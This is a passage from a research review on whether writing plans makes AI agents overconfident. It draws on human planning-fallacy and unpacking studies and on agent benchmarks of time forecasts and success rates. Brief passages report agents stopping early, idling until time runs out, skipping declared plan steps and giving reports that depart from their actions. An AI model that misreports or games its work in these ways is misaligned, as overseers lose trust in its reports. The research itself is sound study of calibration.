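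The students described almost six problems on average, but this made no significant difference to their final forecasts. They judged their worst-case scenarios implausible (4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for the realistic ones) and apparently disregarded them. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did. In a later experiment, Newby-Clark and colleagues varied the scenarios' plausibility and found that even plausible pessimistic ones had little effect.

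Models in *OWE-Bench* that named a risk were no less optimistic either, so listing risks in a plan may do little to reduce an agent's optimism unless something makes the agent account for those risks.

Other attempts to reduce underestimation have had mixed results. Byram (1997) had people list possible surprises or imagine several scenarios before they built a computer stand, but they still underestimated the time by 36%. In Connolly and Dean (1997), students on a programming course no longer underestimated how long an assignment would take after they described how similar tasks could take much more or much less time than planned. All of these experiments measured forecasts of time.

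Research on people's belief that something will happen is closer to the question about agents. According to Newby-Clark and colleagues, Koehler (1991) showed that people who imagine or explain an event become more convinced that it will occur. A plan explains how success will come about, so this human finding most directly predicts higher stated probabilities after planning. However, it concerns belief in general, not the chance of completing one's own tasks.

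In the first experiment of Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people who wrote reasons for and against their preferred hypothesis were less overconfident than people who wrote none, but a second experiment did not replicate this result. Reasons against the hypothesis affected confidence more than reasons for it, perhaps because people think of favourable reasons unprompted.

Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that, across studies, considering alternative scenarios lowered people's confidence when they made up the scenarios themselves and raised it when researchers supplied them. They suggest that people find their own scenarios more plausible. Agents might not follow this pattern, since writing several plans of their own did not improve calibration for two of the agents in the Minecraft experiment.

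### How much depends on wanting to finish

People seem to lose their optimism when they predict how long someone else will take. Buehler and colleagues had observers predict when other students would finish the computer tutorial. The observers relied more on past experience and overestimated how long the students would take. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people took pessimistic scenarios into account when they forecast for someone else, and concluded that motivation makes people dismiss such scenarios when they forecast for themselves.

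Financial incentives have similar effects. In research by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997), taxpayers who expected a refund predicted that they would send in their forms 27.6 days before the deadline, but sent them 15.2 days before it. Those who expected no refund predicted 16.9 days and sent them 12.9 days before. The error was about 12 days for those who expected a refund and 4 days for those who didn't, though these are differences between medians.

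Brunnermeier and colleagues built a model in which some optimism is worth its cost. A person has to do a job over two periods and finds each extra hour in a period more unpleasant than the one before. Believing that little work remains is pleasant, but it leads the person to do too little at first. The belief that makes the person happiest overall is

believed remaining work = (1 − d) / (3 + d) × expected remaining work

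where d, between 0 and 1, is how much the person later cares about the memory of work already done. If d is 0 and the two halves of the job are equal on average, the happiest belief is that only a third of the second half remains. The person then does two thirds of a fair share in the first period and, on average, twice as much as that in the second. The model predicts that rewards for finishing fast will increase optimism, as they did for the taxpayers, and that rewards for accurate forecasts will reduce it.

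An agent's overconfidence probably has causes other than a stake in the outcome. People become cautious when they judge someone else's work, but agents that assessed another agent's SWE-bench Pro patches still made forecasts that were far too high on average. If a stake in the outcome drives much of the effect of planning in people, that part of the effect may not carry over to agents, though the tidiness of a plan could still make them overconfident.

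### Bad memory as an alternative explanation

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed an explanation that does not involve planning. People may base their forecasts on past tasks but remember those tasks as having taken less time than they did. Their forecasts would then be too short even when they took the outside view. Testing this requires comparing the actual time a task took with both the time people predicted and the time they remember.

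Faulty memory doesn't fully explain people's optimistic predictions. Students in the tutorial experiment remembered usually finishing about a day before deadlines, and their predictions would have been far too pessimistic if they had relied on this. Taxpayers in the refund study also accurately remembered when they had sent their forms in earlier years, but expected to be quicker this time. Roy and colleagues accept that faulty memory may operate alongside other causes.

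Part of the disagreement comes from what people forecast. Wiese and colleagues separate working time, the hours spent on a task, from completion time, when it is finished. Completion time also depends on interruptions, other commitments and procrastination. In their study of real projects, people expected to finish a day earlier than they did, but predicted 17.4 hours of work and reported 17.3. This suggests they misjudged the delays rather than the work. However, the reported hours came from memory. If people remember tasks as shorter than they were, as Roy and colleagues argue, the work took longer than reported and the forecasts were less accurate than they seemed.

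The length of the task also matters. Roy and colleagues describe experiments by Burt and Kemp (1994) in which students overestimated the time short errands would take, by 174% for buying a stamp, which took less than a minute, and by 306% for filling in a form. By contrast, students in Connolly and Dean's first experiment underestimated the time for a programming project of about 11 hours by 18%. People therefore have no single bias about time that agents could share or reverse.

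### Agents' forecasts of their running time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, which ranged from exam questions to software engineering and automated research. In separate runs, the agents worked on the same tasks without a time limit and stopped when they chose.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median running time | Typical error | Average forecast ÷ running time |
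|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8× | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9× | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6× | 1.3 |

The typical error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so a forecast three times too long and one three times too short both score 3. In the last column, errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do in the overconfidence gap. Sol is clearly biased towards long forecasts. Fable is mildly biased, and most of its error is scatter.

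Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also checked whether forecasts rise in step with running times, by fitting

log(forecast) = a + b × log(running time)

If b is 1, a task that takes twice as long gets a forecast twice as long. b was 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so their forecasts were close to proportional to running time. Older agents did much worse in a preliminary study on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, b was 0.24 and 0.19, so doubling the running time raised the forecast by less than a fifth. Both guessed around an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated (99 minutes forecast, 85 minutes taken) only because its runs happened to average about that long. GPT-5.5 made similar guesses but finished in 17.5 minutes on average.

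In another preliminary experiment, which is closer to planning, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast their running times with the task prompt alone, with the documentation added, and with a sandbox for trying things out as well. More information did not consistently reduce either agent's error, and it led Sol to predict longer running times, although both agents already tended to overestimate. If writing a plan works like a closer look at the task, it might also make an agent expect more work. But a plan contains no new observations, and no group in this experiment had to write one.

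Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that some models overestimate their running time and others underestimate it. Four models estimated how many seconds they would need for 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or a summary. The median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models gave estimates that were too short, at 0.55 times the real duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. According to the paper's summary, estimates overshoot by four to seven times, but that fits only the two larger models.

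OLMo also overestimated the duration of easy tasks (1.79 times the real duration) and underestimated that of very hard ones (0.39 times). On six longer tasks with tools, initial estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10, whether or not the agent succeeded. After one of these tasks, which ran for ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that it had taken 30 seconds.

Garikaparthi's explanation is that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people, but not how fast they themselves run. That fits the long forecasts of GPT-5, which gave human-scale times for tasks that took seconds. It can't fully explain the forecasts of newer agents, which differed for agents and people in a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko. Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol forecast about three times as long. Both agents allowed for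 their own speed, though Sol still overestimated its own running time.

An agent can't rely on a sense of elapsed time either. When agents estimated how long a finished run had taken, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07 with timestamps and other time cues, and 5.38 without them. An agent that starts a fresh session also has no memory of its earlier runs. Its forecast may be too optimistic or too pessimistic, but this isn't the planning fallacy in the strict sense, which involves disregarding a record of past runs. Whether agents would use such a record if they had one is a separate question.

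### Why long time forecasts can go with overconfidence

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call the agents' bias the reverse of the human planning fallacy, but the comparison is loose. People are most reliably optimistic about completion time, which includes procrastination and time spent on other things, whereas an agent's running time is mostly working time. The median runs also lasted only 6 to 13 minutes, and people often overestimate how long such short tasks will take.

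A greater difficulty is that running time ends when the agent stops, whether or not it has solved the task. Suppose an agent forecasts 15 minutes and an 80% chance of success for each of ten coding tasks. It judges each task finished and stops after 6 minutes, but only four of the ten solutions pass hidden tests. The agent looks cautious about time, because every forecast was 2.5 times the actual running time, even though its overconfidence gap is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

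Now suppose that each of the six failed tasks would have needed 40 minutes of work to get right. Measured against that, the agent's forecast of 15 minutes was far too short. For any failed task,

running time < time needed for a correct solution

and a forecast can easily lie between the two. It is then too long by the measure in *AgentTime* and too short by the one a student with an unfinished thesis would recognise. Time forecasts like these can't show whether an agent is overconfident about success unless someone also records which runs succeeded and what chance the agent gave them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not ask for that chance.

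A habit of stopping early would make an agent more likely to overestimate both its running time and its chance of success, since it shortens the run and makes failure more likely. There is some evidence of this habit. On ProgramBench, Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of how complex the task was, and scored 82.0%. Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, though it may simply be better at these tasks. In a comparison within one agent, Fable scored 36% on a computer-use task when the user asked it to work for 15 minutes and 100% when the user asked for an hour.

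That task was not typical. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared scores at the shortest and longest requested durations for each task. The longest was usually 16 times the shortest, but scores were the same for nearly two thirds of tasks and rose for about a quarter. Fable hardly used the extra time, so its results are weak evidence of what more work would have achieved. Astra ran about 12 times as long and improved on only 23% of tasks, but it spent some of that time checking finished work or sleeping until the time was up. Stopping early probably explains some failures, but more time alone would not fix most of the others.

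One model can make both errors, though on different tasks. Astra overestimated its running time on two thirds of the tasks in *AgentTime*, and in *OWE-Bench* all fourteen models, including Astra, forecast higher hidden scores than they achieved.

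## Splitting a task into steps: unpacking and multiplied probabilities

A plan replaces a short description of a task, such as "fix the login error", with a list of its parts. Psychologists call this unpacking. It can change people's estimates even when both descriptions refer to the same thing, and the direction of the change depends on what the list contains. Much of the research uses lists of alternatives, such as the diseases a patient might have, where only one has to be true. The steps of a plan are different because all of them have to work.

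### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler set out the best-known account of unpacking in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person has in mind for it. If either A or B must be true, but not both, then

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

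Suppose that fixing the login error has support 6 and failing to fix it has support 2. The judged probability of success is then 6/8, or 0.75. Unpacking either outcome can change this judgment without any new information about the error. If failure is unpacked into a wrong diagnosis, a fix that breaks another feature, and tests that will not run, each with support 1.5, its total support rises to 4.5 and the judged probability of success falls to 6/10.5, or about 0.57. If success is instead unpacked into two possible repairs with support 4 each, and failure stays a single item with support 2, the judged probability of success rises to 8/10, or 0.80.

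The figure of 0.57 is a limit. In 1997, Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory so that a list can have less support than its parts have when people judge them one at a time:

s(failure) ≤ s(the three kinds in one list) ≤ sum of s for each kind judged separately

Naming the three kinds of failure could therefore leave the judged probability of success anywhere between 0.57 and 0.75. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give two reasons why a list can add support. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it may make the ones they had considered stand out more.

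Unpacking also affects experts' estimates. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while doctors with the long list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that unpacking the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis could reduce overconfidence. Their experiment had no true diagnosis to score against, so it can't show whether the lower estimates were more accurate.

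Asking about the opposite outcome does not have the same effect. Medical students judged either the chance that a heart-attack patient would survive a hospital stay or the chance that the patient would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% for survival and 21% for death, which add up to 99%. If agents behave similarly, asking for the chance of failure instead of success should change little unless the question also names ways to fail.

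Koehler and colleagues found a further effect that could matter for plans. The more support people have for a hypothesis, the less thoroughly they seem to consider its unnamed alternatives. Applied to success and failure, their formula is

s(failure) = (1 − b × s(success)) × sum of s for each kind of failure

where b is a positive constant. In the login example, b has to be about 0.093 to give failure its support of 2. If a plan raises the support for success from 6 to 8 and nothing else changes, the judged probability of success rises from 0.75 to 0.80. By this formula, however, the support for failure also falls, to about 1.2, and the judged probability reaches 0.87. A convincing plan could thus raise confidence twice, by adding evidence for success and by making failure seem less worth examining. Koehler and colleagues tested the idea on judgments such as which of four subjects a student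 was majoring in, so its extension to plans is speculative.

Naming specific examples of an event does not always make it seem more likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that naming typical examples had no effect on how likely people judged the event to be, and naming atypical ones made it seem less likely. In one of their examples, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease", apparently because the list narrowed their attention to the diseases it named (recounted in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014). Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, also found that detail can make an event seem less likely. For example, rolling a 2, 4 or 6 seems less likely than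 rolling an even number. They attribute this to longer descriptions being harder to process.

A poor list of risks could therefore make an agent more confident. If the agent lists a full disk and a dropped connection, and both are rare, the support for failure might fall from 2 to 1. The judged probability of success would rise from 0.75 to 6/7, or about 0.86.

### Steps that must all succeed

An agent that has to find a setting, change it and add a test succeeds only if all three steps work, whereas one fatal disease is enough to kill a patient. Naming the steps does not add ways to succeed, unlike naming the two possible repairs earlier.

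The same list is also a list of ways to fail, because the plan fails if any step does. Support theory does not predict which way a forecaster will read it. The steps add support to success if the forecaster takes them as evidence that a route exists, and to failure if the forecaster considers how each one might go wrong. Most plans describe steps as things that will happen ("change the setting", "add a test"), which favours the optimistic reading.

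A plan can't be more likely to work than its least likely step. People sometimes break this rule of probability by judging two events to be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A detailed plan is a long conjunction, so its details could make it more believable even as they make it less likely to happen exactly as written.

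Time forecasts are simpler because the durations of steps add up. Remembering a forgotten step lengthens the forecast, which usually makes it less optimistic.

### Named steps and time estimates

Kruger and Evans (2004) found that people gave longer time estimates when they first unpacked a task into its parts. Participants who first listed the people they had to buy gifts for predicted more days of Christmas shopping than participants who gave an estimate straight away. Listing the operations involved in formatting a document also lengthened estimates without changing how long the work took, so the estimates were more accurate. Unpacking lengthened estimates for a complex task with four kinds of formatting change, but had no significant effect for a simpler one with two.

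Hadjichristidis and colleagues varied which parts the question named. Their participants did not list the parts themselves, and all the tasks were hypothetical.

| Task | Parts named in the question | Mean estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Format a document | None | 8.5 |
| Format a document | Italics and boldface | 6.2 |
| Format a document | Special phonetic characters | 12.7 |
| Prepare for a date | None | 57.8 |
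| Prepare for a date | Taking off jogging clothes and shoes | 74.5 |
| Prepare for a date | Putting on the chosen clothes and shoes | 48.8 |
| Prepare for a date (new participants) | None | 49.3 |
| Prepare for a date (new participants) | Taking a shower | 65.2 |
| Prepare for a date (new participants) | Getting dressed | 58.1 |

Naming quick operations shortened estimates for the document, and naming slow ones seemed to lengthen them, but only the shortening was statistically clear compared with naming nothing. For the date, naming an early step produced longer estimates than naming a late one. Hadjichristidis and colleagues attribute this to people imagining the steps after the named one more fully than the steps before it. In a follow-up with 67 people, those who read about the early step reported more mental simulation.

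They conclude that typical parts, such as showering, make no difference because people think of them anyway. The evidence is weak. The two groups that read about typical parts gave estimates 9 and 16 minutes longer than the group that read about none. With 125 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Some results contradict Kruger and Evans. Xiao (2025), in *Essays on the Consumer Journey of Goal Planning and Goal Pursuit*, asked 399 people how long it would take to format sets of dictionary entries. Half saw only the total number, and half saw the same entries divided into three equal groups. For 30 entries, the average estimates were about 62 minutes undivided and 43 minutes divided (converted from the published means of logarithms). For nine entries, the difference was smaller and not quite significant.

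Dividing the work also made people plan to do more of it. Those who planned how many puzzles to do in each of three categories chose 60 in total, while those who gave one number chose 35. The first group did not expect the work to take more effort. According to Xiao, these larger plans did not lead people to complete more.

The difference seems to lie in how people divide the task. Kruger and Evans had people list the different operations within one job, which can reveal its complexity. Xiao split a set of similar jobs into smaller batches, which makes each batch look manageable. An agent's plan can do either. "Update the first ten files, then the next ten, then the last ten" splits the work into batches without revealing any difficulty, while "Update the files, migrate the database, then restart the service" lists operations that can fail in different ways.

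The effect of unpacking also depends on what people think about while they do it. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite research by Peetz, Buehler and Wilson (2010), which found that thinking about a task in concrete detail lengthened time estimates when people focused on obstacles and shortened them when people focused on plans. This is the closest human result to the question about agents, and it suggests that detail by itself has no fixed effect.

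Two smaller studies also found limits to unpacking. Huang (2021) found that unpacking a to-do list did not reduce underestimation among online workers. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, coming from chance rather than missing knowledge. When an agent does not know where a bug is, its uncertainty comes mostly from missing knowledge.

### When larger forecasts are better

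Even when unpacking reliably shifts a forecast in one direction, it makes the forecast more accurate only if the forecast was wrong in the other direction. Kruger and Evans could not test this limit because their participants always underestimated to begin with. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues tested it with spending forecasts in *Bigger Not Better* (2015). Participants forecast their spending either before or after listing their expected expenses, and later reported what they had spent. The table shows averages in dollars.

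| Period or event | Forecast before listing | Actual | Forecast after listing | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| Weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| Holiday trip | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| Week (later study) | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| Single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Listing expenses raised people's spending forecasts every time. People had greatly underestimated their spending in ordinary weeks, and listing expenses removed that error. For weekends, trips and single events, their forecasts had been fairly accurate or only a little low, and listing expenses made them overestimate.

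The improvement in weekly forecasts was also partly luck. In both studies of weekly spending, people who listed their expenses before forecasting went on to spend more than people who listed them afterwards. In the first study, the people who listed first forecast 170 dollars. If they had spent only 131 dollars, as the other group did, their forecast would have been 39 dollars too high. That error is almost as large as the other group's, whose forecast was 48 dollars too low.

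Listing expenses first did not reliably help distinguish high spenders from low spenders. The correlation between forecast and actual spending fell in three of the five comparisons, and for weekends it fell from 0.80 to 0.19. In the first study, people bought only about half of the items they had listed. Participants' confidence in their forecasts did not change in any of the studies.

If unpacking works like this in agents, listing possible failures would lower every forecast by roughly the same amount. This would help an agent that forecasts 70% and succeeds 35% of the time, but it would make a well-calibrated agent underconfident.

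### The arithmetic of steps

An agent can also use its plan to estimate its chance of success by assigning each step a probability and multiplying them. If ten steps are independent and each has a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. For twenty such steps, it is about 0.36.

Small errors in estimating each step therefore become large errors in estimating the whole task. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of its SWE-bench Pro tasks, but its assessors had forecast 70% on average. If every task consisted of ten equally hard, independent steps, a 35% success rate would mean a 90% chance of success per step, and a 70% forecast would mean 96.5%. An error of less than 7 percentage points per step could thus produce a 35-point error for the task.

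Multiplication is exact, even for steps that affect each other, if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

An agent can misjudge its overall chance of success if it multiplies the steps' individual chances, because the steps may not be independent. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, all ten could succeed in anywhere from 50% to 95% of attempts. The figure is 50% if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, because the ten 5% failure rates then add up, and 95% if the steps always fail together. Multiplying gives about 60%, which is close to the bottom of this range.

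The table shows how other assumptions change the result for a plan of ten steps at 0.95.

| Assumption | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, one attempt each | 0.60 |
| One shared fault ruins 3% of tasks, other failures independent | 0.79 |
| One retry per step, agent notices half of its failures | 0.77 |
| One retry per step, agent notices every failure | 0.98 |
| Plan omits five more steps at 0.90 each | 0.35 |
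| Steps rest on a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time | 0.42 |

Shared causes of failure raise the chance that all steps succeed because they concentrate failures in the same attempts. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time overall, but a broken test environment ruins every step in 3% of attempts, each step must succeed about 97.9% of the time in the rest. All ten steps then succeed in 0.97 × 0.979¹⁰ of attempts, or about 79%. An agent that multiplied ten accurate rates of 0.95 would forecast 60% and be underconfident by 19 points.

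Retries raise the chance of success further, but only if the agent notices that a step has failed and the second attempt does not fail for the same reason. Agents often miss such failures. In *FeatureArc*, passing a test the agent had written was almost no evidence that its code would pass the hidden tests. The agent may also be able to try a different approach. If the plan has a 60% chance of working and the other approach would rescue half of the failures, the task succeeds 80% of the time.

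Omitted steps lower the true chance of success, and so does a mistake in the plan as a whole, which can't be seen in any individual step. An agent can find the timeout setting, change it and add a test, all without error, and still not fix the login if the cause was a damaged cookie. The step probabilities measure how likely the agent is to carry out the plan correctly, so the forecast also needs to include the chance that doing so completes the task.

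A more elaborate plan can also lower an agent's forecast even when the work is the same. Splitting a step in two should not change the chance of success, so a step at 0.95 should become two steps at about 0.975 each. If the agent instead gives every step 0.95, whatever its size, then rewriting ten steps as twenty lowers its forecast for the whole task from 0.60 to 0.36. Rounding has a similar effect. Ten steps with a true chance of 0.97 each give 0.74, but the forecast drops to 0.60 if the agent rounds each one to 0.95.

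If an agent multiplies the probabilities of its steps, more detailed planning would tend to make it less confident, whereas a persuasive story would make it more confident. The two effects could cancel out, leaving forecasts that look calibrated on one set of tasks but are miscalibrated on another. Multiplying is a useful check when an agent claims a 99% chance of success for a plan with twenty uncertain steps, but the product is not reliable enough to replace a forecast.

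### Whether models' probabilities fit together

Multiplying also requires that a model's probabilities for the parts be consistent with its probability for the whole. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models, all several generations old. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather, and requested the probability of each event alone and of various combinations. One of their checks was

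Z = P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B)

which should be zero, because the first two terms are the separate parts of the third. The models' answers broke such rules in the same pattern as people's do, with larger errors when more terms were added than subtracted. Larger models were more consistent, but none was perfectly so. The questions included the probability of both events together, so they resemble asking about two steps and then the whole, although the events were not parts of a task.

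These errors do not require support theory. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people estimate a probability from the share of remembered cases in which the event happened, and misread each case with a small probability d. If the true share is p, then on average

estimate = (1 − 2d) × p + d

This pulls every estimate towards 0.5. When people judge n separate parts of an event, their estimates add up to (n − 1) × d more than their estimate for the whole. For three kinds of failure and d = 0.05, the excess is 0.10. The formula explains why separate estimates add up to too much, but not why naming the parts within a single question changes the answer, because the average estimate depends only on p and d.

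Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different theory, in which a model combines a few imagined samples with a prior belief, but it leads to the same formula for the average estimate. For a plan with ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success, this bias distorts the product of the step estimates much more than a direct estimate of the whole plan. With d = 0.05, the average estimate for each step is 0.905. Multiplying ten of these gives 0.37, while a direct estimate would average 0.59, close to the true 0.60.

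However, a pull towards 50% can't explain the overconfidence of coding agents. For tasks with a 22% success rate, it could raise the average forecast to at most 50%, but Gemini 3 Pro's assessors gave an average forecast of 99%. Something else must be raising those forecasts, such as a tendency to give high numbers or a one-sided account of the task.

Agents also express confidence in words, and may call the steps of a plan "likely" to work. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability they assign to eleven such expressions. They then added the percentages for pairs of opposites and subtracted 100.

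| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 |

The models' numbers came closer to 100 than people's did. Petridis and colleagues call the negative values subadditivity and compare them with unpacking, but in support theory, subadditive judgments of the parts add up to more than the whole, and these add up to less. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) reported that human judgments of events can also add up to less than the whole. But a model that interprets "unlikely" as 20% and "likely" as 70% is not being inconsistent, because it has not judged any event. The table is evidence about how models interpret these words, and only weak evidence about whether a model's forecasts for the steps of a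 task would be consistent with its forecast for the whole task.

The words a plan uses for probability still matter to anyone who reads it. Most models gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do, and on average the models put "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people. When the models also had to explain their choice, most gave more consistent numbers across attempts, but the numbers were still higher than people's, and the models disagreed with each other more.

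## What planning does to success itself, and how to test its effect on overconfidence

If a plan raised an agent's forecasts and its success rate by 5 points each, the overconfidence gap would stay the same. Recent experiments suggest that plans usually change the success rate by only a few points, and sometimes lower it. In two of these experiments, the agents didn't write the plans themselves.

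### Plans supplied to the agent

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents plans that set priorities, such as whether to look up hotels' ratings or prices first. Three models attempted each of 40 tasks three times without a plan and three times with each of two plans that had opposite priorities, for 1,080 runs in all. On customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, the plans changed success rates by between −6.7 and +5.1 percentage points, and all twelve 95% intervals included or touched zero. On 12 tasks in other simulated applications, the changes ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points.

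This doesn't show that plans have no effect. Each customer-service comparison had only 39 or 45 runs per condition, far too few to detect a change of 5 points. The plans also differed only in which of two useful items to look up first, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote all of them, including those for the other two models. The agents did follow the plans. On the customer-service tasks, switching which item the plan put first changed how often they looked up a given item first by 82 to 100 points. With a plan, Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 50% more tokens on the airline tasks, without a clear gain in success.

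A general workflow seems to help more. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model work on a code repository. SWE-agent's standard instructions tell the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Without these instructions, all four models tested fixed fewer issues on SWE-bench Verified. The drop was large for DeepSeek-R1 but small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed a similar workflow anyway.

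Liu and colleagues also conclude that an incomplete workflow is worse than no workflow. Part of the harm they measured was an artefact of malformed tool calls. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these on 349 issues when the instructions left out reproducing the bug, and on 413 issues when the instructions only added a summary at the end.

Repeated runs changed some of the other results. Across the four models, 96 fixes at first seemed possible only without the standard workflow, but repeated runs confirmed only 31 of these. Moving the patch ahead of the reproduction step raised the number of issues DeepSeek-V3 fixed from 191 to 196, but over repeated runs its success rate was 38.3% with the standard order and 38.0% with the new one.

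### Plans agents write for themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's question. Its agents either acted one step at a time or wrote a plan first and then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. The table shows success rates in percent without and with the plan, averaged over three runs of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
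|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 44.0 → 48.0 | 53.5 → 54.0 | 11.2 → 15.3 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 5.8 → 3.8 | 4.2 → 3.6 | 5.1 → 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (code) | 38.4 → 36.0 | 17.9 → 22.3 | 12.7 → 12.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 45.5 → 47.2 | 33.2 → 33.8 | 31.8 → 30.4 |

Success rose in six of the twelve comparisons and fell in the other six, with an average change of less than 1 point. If writing a plan raises an agent's forecasts by more than that, most of the increase will be added overconfidence.

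Plans helped much more when software made the agent carry them out. On SWE-bench Verified, a program that split each task into subgoals and handed them to separate workers beat the agents without a plan by 6 to 16 points. DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks reached 91.8% with a program that tried several plans and kept the best-looking result, which also gave the model more attempts. Both programs changed more than the plan, so the gains don't measure the value of planning alone.

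In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for planning. They took 158 website tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts, and found that agents with a written plan solved 45 of them at least once. But the planning agents had 195 attempts at each task, counting all models and plan formats. If a task had a 2% chance of success per attempt, with or without a plan, agents would fail all 25 attempts 60% of the time, but would solve it at least once in 195 further attempts 98% of the time. Without 195 further attempts by agents that had no plan, the 45 solutions are weak evidence that planning made the difference.

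More planning does not steadily improve success. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, varied how often Llama-3.3-70B wrote a new plan in two simulated environments. The model did best at intermediate frequencies, and in a graph-search task it backtracked most when it planned before every action. Zhang (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, found that one full plan, revised only when needed, was as accurate as step-by-step planning and used a third to half as many tokens. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the most expensive planning strategies cost up to 20 to 30 times more without raising average success.

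### Why a good-looking plan can mislead

An agent can carry out every step of its plan correctly and still fail, because it judged the plan feasible on partial information. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, built a system to reduce such failures. In each round, a planner writes nine candidate plans, and three agents with different memories rate their feasibility from 1 to 5. The system uses these ratings to choose a plan, and when its choice differs from the planner's own, it stores a warning for later rounds. Average accuracy on six sets of questions rose from 36.5% to 46.3%.

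The system without these additions also planned, so the gain of almost 10 points comes from a change in how the system plans. On the four question sets where Wang and colleagues tested choosing among plans by itself, accuracy rose slightly on one, fell on two and stayed the same on the other. The gain appeared only when the system also stored the warnings. They attribute the original failures to unjustified confidence in the plans, but they did not compare the feasibility ratings with outcomes, so the study does not measure overconfidence.

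Oota and colleagues compared ratings of plans with outcomes. A language model rated the household plans of DeepSeek's ordinary planning agent 2.84 out of 3 on average, yet the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. The correlation between a plan's rating and success was never above 0.18 for any way of planning they tested. Ratings so close to the maximum leave little room for a correlation, but a forecaster would face the same problem, since nearly every plan looks good.

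Agents also stray from their plans. In the same study, agents completed all the steps in order for 37% to 50% of household plans with four or five steps, but for only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because longer plans have more steps to miss. Still, an elaborate plan may raise an agent's confidence but then have little effect on what it does.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found the same pattern in 2,646 real coding sessions in which the agent had stated a plan. Agents skipped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. This probably understates the share, because the comparison sorted steps into six broad types and any edit could count as the planned one. Departing from the plan didn't predict whether a developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35), though unchanged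 code isn't always correct.

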